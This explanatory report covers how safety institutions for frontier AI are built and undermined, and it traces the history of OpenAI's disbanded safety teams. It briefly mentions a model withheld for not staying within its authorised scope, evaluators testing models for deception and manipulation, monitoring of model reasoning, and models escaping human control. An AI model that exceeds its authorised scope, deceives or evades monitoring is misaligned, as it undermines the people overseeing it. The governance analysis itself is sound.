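# How safety institutions for frontier AI get established, inside companies and in government

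## What are these safety institutions, and what do they depend on?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which examines whether AI could be regulated the way drugs are, describes frontier systems as general-purpose, costly to develop, open to misuse, and risky for society as well as for individual users. The dangers that developers and governments discuss most are help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape human control.

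Over the past few years, companies and governments have built safety institutions, meaning lasting bodies or rules whose job is to find dangers in AI systems and constrain how developers respond to them. Some sit inside companies, some in government, and a few in between, and their powers differ widely. Nearly all are in an awkward position because they get their authority, money, access or staff from the companies or politicians they are meant to check.

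### Six kinds of institution

The most familiar kind of safety institution is the internal safety team, made up of employees who test models for dangerous abilities and work on safeguards. In its first safety framework, written in 2023, OpenAI gave this work to a Preparedness team, which was to run evaluations, monitor and forecast risks, and report regularly to an internal advisory group.

At board level, a committee of directors may oversee management's safety decisions. OpenAI (2025) says its Safety and Security Committee dates from May 2024 and oversees major model releases. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

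A safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is usually an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from the Emirati company G42. The company must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. The same assessment gives G42 90% for having a management risk committee, whose four members are all company officers, and 0% for naming a person responsible for each major risk.

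A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to work as "embedded assessors" with access to internal material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

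Governments have their own testing institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points out that the British institute rests on a ministerial decision rather than an act of Parliament. It sees unreleased models because developers choose to show them, and it cannot block a release it considers unsafe.

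The last kind of institution is a regulator with legal powers. The strongest version is what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines. The firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage. Without the data, the regulator would be guessing, but many rules require tests or disclosure without giving anyone the power to block a product. AI laws so far mostly require less than approval regulation does. Rost reads California's frontier AI law as creating duties to report incidents but no authority over deployment, while the EU's AI Act does let authorities withdraw systems that break its rules.

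### The dependence problem

All six need some mix of authority to act, money, computing power, access to the models, and people with the expertise to understand them. The money and computing power are needed because testing a large model means running it many times on expensive chips. The table shows where these resources usually come from.

| Institution | What it needs | Who supplies it | Who can take it away |
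|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | A say in release decisions; salaries and computing power; unreleased models; skilled researchers | The developer's executives | The same executives, by moving staff or computing power or closing the team; the researchers, by leaving |
| Board committee or trust | Power under the company's founding documents; timely information; independent technical advice | The board and the founding documents; management supplies most of the information | Whoever can replace the members or amend the documents; management, by telling them little or late |
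| Safety framework | Authority over managers; staff, models and computing power for the tests that trigger it | The developer that wrote it, and in some places a law that requires one | The developer, by rewriting it within whatever limits the law sets |
| Third-party evaluator | Permission to look and to publish; funding and computing power; models and internal records; specialists | The developer for access and often computing power; donors or clients for salaries | The developer, by refusing access or letting an agreement lapse; the funders |
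| Government testing institute | An official mandate; public money; unreleased models; specialists | Ministers and legislatures for mandate and money; developers for the models | Ministers, by changing its remit or budget; developers, by withdrawing cooperation |
| Regulator with legal powers | A statute; a budget; a right to information; staff who can judge it | The legislature for powers and money; companies for most of the data, under legal duty | The legislature, the courts, or a higher level of government that overrides the law |

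The dependence problem is that a safety institution gets its powers and resources from those it is meant to constrain. In the first five rows, the developer or its management holds something the institution cannot do without, and in the last row the politicians do.

An outside assessor can depend on the company it assesses in several ways at once. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies their devices and workspace, and pays for the computing power. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. But Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will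 tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted findings.

People disagree about how much an outsider can learn on such terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is much more than a tester gets by typing questions into a finished product. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal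 messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, raises what looks like a more serious gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The evaluators examine models, and even deep access to those won't show whether the company behaves as it promised.

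Legal powers reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug regulation assumes an identifiable product, identifiable firms, known ways to measure the risks, and an industry in which nobody can easily develop or test a product in secret. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions. A regulator that cannot tell what a company is building, or cannot interpret the test results, must rely on the company's explanations. Regulators also need staff and a budget. Rost notes that by early 2025 only three of the EU's 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires.

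Approval regulation makes companies depend on their regulator. A drug company makes most of its money from new products, so it wants to be on good terms with the officials who will judge the next one. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this gives even a very profitable firm strong reasons to behave well. A voluntary evaluator has no comparable leverage, because a developer that is unhappy with it can find another or do without.

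Dependence comes in degrees. Courts depend on legislatures for their budgets and still rule against governments. It seems to matter most whether the institution depends on the party it scrutinizes, how much that party would lose by cutting off what it supplies, and whether the institution could get it elsewhere. When an industry could cut off its regulator with little loss and the regulator has no other source, the regulator risks regulatory capture, which means that it comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

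### A dangerous result two weeks before release

Suppose a developer that follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) plans to release a model in two weeks. Its safety team finds that the model can give someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. The framework classifies this as a "High" capability. The developer may not deploy the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

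The finding goes first to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject this advice, so the group cannot postpone anything by itself, and the executives who answer for the launch also decide whether to delay it. The group's own standing is not especially secure either. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that, under the 2023 rules, the chief executive appointed its members to one-year terms.

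If the group asks for a delay, Leadership can refuse without abandoning the framework. It only has to conclude that a filter on biology questions, ready by launch day, minimises the risk "sufficiently". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the document does not secure any mitigation practice. That verdict is harsh, because some of the framework's language is firm. If a model has a "Critical" capability, such as producing a biological agent from start to finish without human help, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. However, people inside the company judge whether a model has reached that threshold.

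The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above Leadership and oversees these decisions. Directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, so their objection would matter if they learned of the disagreement in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It is vaguer about the higher levels, where the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

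Outsiders have less information and authority. An evaluator working under Transluce's terms could alert the committee if the finding fell within its assignment. It could not warn the public, because the agreement forbids publishing results about internal-only models, which include a model two weeks from launch. The UK institute would know about the finding only if the developer had shared the model or the result, and it could only urge a delay. If the developer had refused it access, Rost observes, no rule would require anyone to tell Parliament.

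The law adds some substantive paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail. A prosecutor or regulator could hold the company to such a document. But OpenAI itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the launch goes ahead unless someone inside the company stops it. Under approval regulation, the company would have to file its results and wait for approval, and a disagreement between its safety staff and its executives would not decide whether the model launched.

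### Creation, persistence and effect

People who ask whether safety institutions "work" often treat three questions as one: whether anyone creates the institution, whether it lasts, and, hardest of the three, whether it changes any decision.

A statute, a signed agreement, a list of members or a published framework is enough to show that a safety institution was created. These are weak evidence on the later questions, because announcing an institution takes little effort and earns goodwill immediately.

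To judge whether a safety institution has persisted, one would look at its budget, headcount, computing power and formal powers over several years, and above all at whether they survived a change of chief executive or government, or a time when the institution obstructed something its company or government wanted to do. Its name is a poor guide. AISI has operated continuously since November 2023, but Rost counts two changes of mandate in its first 15 months, as its remit narrowed from AI safety in general towards national security. Whether it is still the same institution or a new one has replaced it depends on which of its tasks one cared about.

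Judging a safety institution's effect requires comparing what the developer did with what it would have done without the institution. A cancelled launch can suggest an effect. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope. But to credit a particular team or committee, one would need to know who recommended holding the model back, whether anyone senior wanted to release it anyway, and whether releasing a model that exceeds its instructions would have been bad for business regardless.

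Counting vetoes can also understate an institution's influence. Carpenter and Ezell note that firms test more when they expect the regulator to set a higher bar than their own. A regulator that companies take seriously may therefore reject very little, because companies fix or drop bad products before applying. An institution can have an effect even if it doesn't last, as when a team forces one important delay and loses its budget a month later.

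The opposite case is decoupling, in which the institution endures but the work goes on as before. From outside, it can be very hard to tell apart from success, because both produce a tidy framework, regular meetings and no visible conflict. The evidence that would distinguish them is mostly in internal records of what the safety staff recommended, which recommendations executives rejected, and what happened to the launch date afterwards. The developer owns those records and decides who reads them.

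## Why would a company create a body that can stop it?

A safety team costs its company salaries and computing power even in a year when it delays nothing. If the team can also hold up a launch, it may cost far more. Executives have reasons to set up such teams anyway, and what a company gains from a safety institution is a fair guide to when the company will drop it.

### What the company gets in return

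Some founders believe the technology could kill many people, and they want a check on their own later decisions. A body created for this reason should last as long as the founders keep both that belief and control of the company. It is at risk when a founder leaves or investors take control. It is also at risk if the founders decide that the worst outcome is a less careful rival developing the technology first, because they may then weaken the body out of the same fear that led them to create it.

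Recruitment is a more ordinary motive, since good researchers are scarce and many of them worry about safety. In an economic model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms let socially responsible employees correct social ills, and the firms capture part of the resulting value. An AI developer might capture it by paying lower salaries or keeping employees longer. If this is the motive, the body lasts as long as those employees are hard to replace and willing to quit if the company abolishes it.

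Customers and investors want reassurance too. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* discusses the idea that companies cut pollution voluntarily because pollution is a sign of waste, so reducing it also saves money. Some AI safety work also helps the business, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Safety work that customers can notice should therefore survive a budget cut, while tests for rare catastrophes are more likely to be dropped.

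A company may also create a safety body to limit its liability, since records of tests and sign-offs can help it answer a claim of negligence in court. This motive depends on courts being able to impose serious damages, so a law granting developers immunity would remove most of it. But a written warning that executives ignored is useful evidence for the plaintiff, so the company's lawyers may prefer a safety body that writes less down.

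The last motive is to head off a law, and it gives the clearest prediction. The company should lose interest in the body once the threat of a law is gone, either because legislators gave up or because they passed one. In practice the motives mix, and even executives may not know how much each one matters.

### Heading off a law

Pre-emption by self-regulation means adopting voluntary measures to make a stricter law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a formal model of it for polluting firms. In the model, consumers can campaign for a law, but organising is costly. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily, knowing that consumers will then decide whether a campaign is still worthwhile.

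Economists had long studied how an established firm keeps a newcomer out of its market, typically by investing so heavily that the newcomer would lose money. Maxwell and colleagues apply this idea to politics, where firms keep consumers from pushing for a law by making them better off. The firms need only clean up until the remaining gain from a law no longer covers consumers' cost of fighting for one. The voluntary standard can therefore be weaker than the law would have been, and weaker still if consumers find it harder to organise. Both sides may still gain, because they avoid spending money on a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues give conditions under which self-regulation, if it occurs, leaves nobody worse off once those savings are counted.

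They tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. The stand-in is imprecise because people who join conservation groups also buy products and bring lawsuits, so part of the reduction may be a response to them as customers or plaintiffs rather than to the threat of regulation.

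Suppose a proposed law would cost an AI developer 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. Doing nothing would then cost 60 on average. A voluntary safety body would cost 20 and cut the chance of the law to 20%, so the average total would be 40, with 20 for the body and 20 for the remaining risk. The developer therefore creates the body. Then an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation, and the chance of the law falls to 10% even without the body. Doing nothing would now cost only 10 on average. The body still costs 20, so the developer would drop it even if keeping it reduced the chance of the law to zero.

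More generally, creating the body is worthwhile when it costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by the fall in the law's probability. If the body always cuts that probability by two-thirds, as in the example, the developer breaks even when the probability starts at 30%, because it then faces an average cost of 30 with or without the body. If the law is certain to pass whatever the developer does, or has no chance of passing, the body can't lower its probability, so the threat of the law gives the developer no reason to create one.

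The cost of 20 is also probably made up of separate parts. Suppose 5 pays for a published policy and a committee that meets every quarter, and 15 is the expected cost of delayed launches. When the threat falls to 10%, the developer could keep the policy and quietly stop delaying launches. If outsiders don't notice, its expected cost is about 8 (5 for the policy and committee, and about 3 for the remaining risk of a law), compared with 10 for doing nothing. So the cheap parts of a safety institution can remain after the developer drops the expensive part, which is the part that protects people.

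All this assumes that voluntary measures can make a law less likely. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) gives evidence that they can. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, relatively modest environmental programmes by firms made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. AI developers therefore have a reason to act together, as the chemical industry did with its safety programme, and to include even their least careful competitors.

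The public may be harder to reassure about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries, in which respondents on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference. The survey also found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulation, so a serious accident would probably increase the threat of legislation. But respondents give up nothing by saying they want regulation, and what matters to the developer is how likely legislators are to vote for it.

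### A promise its maker can take back

Legislators, customers and job applicants can foresee that the developer in the example will abolish its body once the threat fades, and this makes the body less valuable from the day the company announces it. They want a credible commitment, which is a promise others can rely on because the one who made it cannot break it or would lose by breaking it.

The classic study, North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), describes how James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the loan only in 1628.

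A ruler can make promises believable by building a record of keeping them, or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. North and Weingast say that history offers very few examples of a good record being enough. A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, because lenders remember. But in a war that threatens the ruler's survival, next year's credit hardly matters. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a promise brings in 50 at once and costs 10 a year forever after. A ruler who discounts the future at 10% a year values that loss at 100 and keeps the promise. If war raises the discount rate to 30%, the same loss is worth only 33, and the ruler breaks the promise. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a rival about to pull ahead. In 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development, and the change covered roughly that case.

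A developer that could really bind itself might win trust that it could not get by asking for it, as the English Crown did after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. North and Weingast argue that the arrangement held because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who ignored it, and because it voted him enough tax revenue that he had less reason to cheat. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which gave the king the means to fight France. Interest on long-term government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6 to 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s.

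Historians have disputed this story. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) responds to critics who say that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterward. North and Weingast's own figures give the critics some support, since the government was still paying 14% on loans in 1693 and 1694. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, makes a point that matters more for AI companies. Whether adding people who can veto a change makes a government's promises more credible depends on the partisan interests of the society. Roughly, a veto protects lenders when the people who hold it want lenders to be repaid.

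An internal safety team has no formal protection if executives can close it without anyone else's consent. Giving the board that decision helps only if enough directors would rather lose a launch than the team. One can therefore judge the strength of a company's promise by who must consent before the company weakens the body, and by what those people would lose by consenting.

### Keeping the form and dropping the work

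The developer that keeps its policy but stops delaying launches is practising decoupling. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why this is common. Organisations adopt the offices and procedures that society considers proper because these bring legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures work. But procedures that outsiders admire often interfere with daily work, especially if managers enforce them strictly, and checking whether they achieve anything might produce embarrassing results. So the organisation keeps the structure and lets staff work as practical needs dictate.

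The symptoms Meyer and Rowan describe are vague goals, ceremonial inspection, and a lack of visible data on results. In their example, hospitals promise to treat patients, which they can always do, and try to ignore their cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this because they also find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

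The tendency is strongest where results are hard to appraise. This is a problem for AI safety because a safety team's most important work is preventing catastrophes, and nobody can count the ones that didn't happen. A company may also follow its policy fully and achieve little, a variant that sociologists call means-ends decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of ethics staff in technology companies, describes AI ethics as a good candidate for it. At a frontier developer, for example, a team might run every test in the safety framework carefully and on time, but the tests might miss the dangerous ability.

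None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations run on good faith, and that committed employees often make things work informally. Research inside technology companies partly supports this. The ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* lack organisational support and have to persuade colleagues through negotiation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which looks at product managers, points to the unclear mandates people face when performance metrics and similar measures leave out ethics. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), however, individuals in a decoupled organisation may have considerable discretion to change it. A safety team without formal power can sometimes persuade a launch manager to delay, but it has no recourse if the manager refuses.

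Decoupling is most harmful when combined with pre-emption. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that a public pledge can create an illusion of significant action when the company has changed nothing. If legislators believe it, the pledge makes a law less likely without making anyone safer.

### When a weak law lowers safety

A company trying to pre-empt regulation may do better by steering legislators towards a weak law than by stopping a law altogether. In De Bettignies and Robinson's model, firms sometimes lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from acting responsibly under them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule in the wrong place can leave a product less safe than no rule.

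In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for some use, such as healthcare. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist, both or neither. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and in performance. The specialist sees the result and can add more of either before the product goes on sale. The two firms divide the revenue in agreed shares, but both get nothing if either withdraws.

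In the paper's simplest case, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, the firms split revenue equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Performance works the same way and doesn't affect the cost of safety, so the table omits it. The figures follow from the paper's formulas. The minimum of 0.45 is illustrative, and the last row uses the two minimums that Laufer and colleagues found give the highest combined payoff.

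| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.45 lowers final safety by a tenth, even though the firms were already reaching 0.50. Because the specialist must deliver 0.45 whatever happens, the developer can spend nothing on safety, let the specialist fill the gap, and still collect half the revenue. The developer earns more than it did with no rule, which gives it a reason to lobby for this sort of law.

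In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist alone has the same effect. Below 0.375, the developer does better by carrying on as before. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety unless it is so demanding that the specialist gives up. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with this kind of cost function, a backfiring rule exists in every game where both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a law. Rules that bind both firms can also backfire if they are weak enough, but a rule on the developer alone cannot.

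In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they would with no rule. They could not have achieved this by agreement, because the specialist moves last and would gain by adding less than it promised. The developer knows this, so it holds back too. Regulation makes each firm's commitment credible to the other, much as Parliament's veto made the Crown's commitments credible to its lenders.

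How far this result applies to frontier AI depends on the model's assumptions. The proofs cover one developer and one specialist, who share revenue and whose costs rise with the square of what they add. Laufer and colleagues leave competition among several firms to later work. Buyers in the model also pay for safety, but real buyers may not when the harm would fall on strangers. The weakest assumption is that safety is a single quantity that the specialist can increase. A healthcare company can add checks on dosage advice, but it cannot make up for a developer's failure to secure the underlying model against theft. Where nobody downstream can fill the gap, the developer's free-riding no longer works as it does in the model, and rules on the developer matter even more.

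### Profit pressure and the "race to the top"

Sceptics argue that competition will defeat internal governance whatever the founders intended. Training a frontier model takes money and chips on a scale that only large investors and technology companies can supply. They expect a return, and they can take their support to a rival. A company that gives up much profit for safety therefore falls behind, and the companies that remain at the frontier are those whose safety bodies never interfered with anything important. On this view, unusual corporate structures don't help much, because the chips and the researchers can move to another company and leave the structure with nothing to govern.

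Competitive pressure is real, but it leaves companies some room for restraint. Only a few firms compete at the frontier, which gives each of them some slack. Investors have put billions into OpenAI while it capped their returns, and into Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Accidents are bad for business, and a company that drops a public commitment may lose staff or face claims that it misled investors by advertising its safeguards to them.

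Anthropic's leaders defend a more hopeful reading, which they call a "race to the top". They argue that a safety-minded developer has to be at the frontier to study the most capable models and to show that safeguards are compatible with commercial success. Customers and researchers then start to expect the same safeguards from its rivals, and legislators get a working example to copy. The obvious objection is that such a developer is also another strong competitor, which increases the pressure it says it wants to relieve. Its example may also tempt legislators to write into law only what the company already finds convenient.

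Competitors have copied the practice of publishing a safety framework, which is now common among frontier developers. But Meyer and Rowan would expect that even if nothing else had changed, because organisations in the same industry tend to adopt similar formal policies while differing in practice. Better evidence for a race to the top would be rivals copying the parts that could hurt their business, such as delaying a profitable launch or giving outsiders access that could embarrass the company.

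*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models while they are running, gives some reason to doubt that companies will get that far by themselves. It rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. Three of the mechanisms it considers cannot work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside verifier. Self-regulation does better than the other scenarios on one measure, keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. Companies could agree to keep it readable, though each would still be tempted to break the agreement if less readable reasoning made its models better.

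## Why do safety teams inside the companies get formed and broken up?

OpenAI's safety teams have left a longer public record than any other developer's, partly because so many of their members spoke publicly after quitting. Four of these teams dealt with the risks of the most capable systems. Three have closed, and OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the fourth has. The teams' names refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

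| Team | Started | Mandate | Promised resources | Ended | Reported reason | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people | 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned, one of them saying that products had come before safety | The researchers belong in the wider research organisation |
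| AGI Readiness | Unclear | Advise on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | None known | October 2024 | Its leader resigned, wanting independence and freedom to publish | Other teams took over the staff and projects |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Promote the company's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity | None known | By February 2026 | Unclear | The staff have other roles |
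| Preparedness | Late 2023 | Test models for catastrophic risks and design safeguards | None known | July 2026, according to the *Financial Times* | Streamlining before a stock-market listing | The team still exists, and its leads report to the head of safety |

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the problem the first team was formed to solve. To train models to behave well, developers rely partly on people judging the answers, but people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, test it hard, and then run it on vast computing power to find better methods. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

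OpenAI used the same post to recruit machine-learning researchers, and the team also helped it keep its existing ones. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a *New Yorker* investigation in which Leike calls the team "a pretty effective retention tool". According to the *New Yorker*, chief executive Sam Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize. An endowed prize would have put the money outside the executives' control, whereas an in-house team had to keep asking them for chips.

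*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. Executives reset the budget for computing power every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between resets. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told the *New Yorker* that it received 1 to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Leike, the team's co-lead, complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

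It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the letter of its promise, because the wording was so loose. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and the bulk in the fourth year. A share of 1 to 2% seems to fall short of 5% a year, but it would fit the last reading, under which the bulk wasn't due until the fourth year began in July 2026. The percentages may also be shares of different totals, since OpenAI tied its promise to the computing power it had secured by July 2023, while the *New Yorker*'s figure is a share of the company's computing power. If the company's computing power had doubled since July 2023, 2% of it would equal 4% of the original amount. OpenAI had also dedicated the promised computing power to superintelligence alignment, a problem it expected many teams to work on, so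 it could have counted chips that the Superalignment team never used.

These excuses don't justify the refusals, but they show why nobody could hold OpenAI to the amount it had pledged. The pledge had no schedule and no agreed measure, and executives could use the chips for other work without an outsider's consent.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed since the team began. If so, Sutskever's standing hadn't been enough to secure the chips even before the vote.

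Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike announced his own resignation two days later. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by arguing for more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. This disagreement about research might justify a reorganisation, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the team for ten months while refusing it the chips its more ambitious ideas needed.

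### How many people left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated in August that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left within months. He put the number at about 30 people before the departures and about 16 after (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate is based on his knowledge of his colleagues, and OpenAI did not offer its own count. But Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Sutskever and Leike, so most of the roughly 14 departures don't rest on Kokotajlo's word alone.

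The estimate depends on who counts as AGI safety staff, and it leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to work on the safety of its current products. Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. His numbers are therefore better evidence that OpenAI lost experienced people than that it halved its safety work. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He could not speak for everyone's motives, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

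Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Because employees who left before then had a strong reason to keep quiet, we can infer very little from their silence about why they left.

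### Two smaller teams

The AGI Readiness team ended more amicably. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* reports that his staff moved to other departments. Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely and had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, though he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find that controversial. A colleague who had worked with him on policy left soon afterwards, saying that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could do more for safe AGI from outside.

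Some of Brundage's projects passed to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* notes that Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati and two important researchers said they were leaving. The announcement looks like an attempt to reassure the remaining staff, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. By February 2026, OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other work, the company confirmed to Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Any project that had come over from AGI Readiness had then lost its team twice in 16 months. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

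### Is Preparedness still a team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team had the closest connection to launch decisions because it was responsible for the tests on which the company's safety framework relies. Its first two leaders did not stay long. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee later described him as the only person in a safety role there with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job about eight months later to write code for healthcare products as a self-described intern. By April 2025, according to a spokesperson, several teams were sharing the preparedness work, while the Safety Advisory Group, the staff panel that reviews test results, handled governance. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness.

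OpenAI changed its safety teams' reporting lines again in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left the same month. One of Axios' unnamed sources saw the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders.

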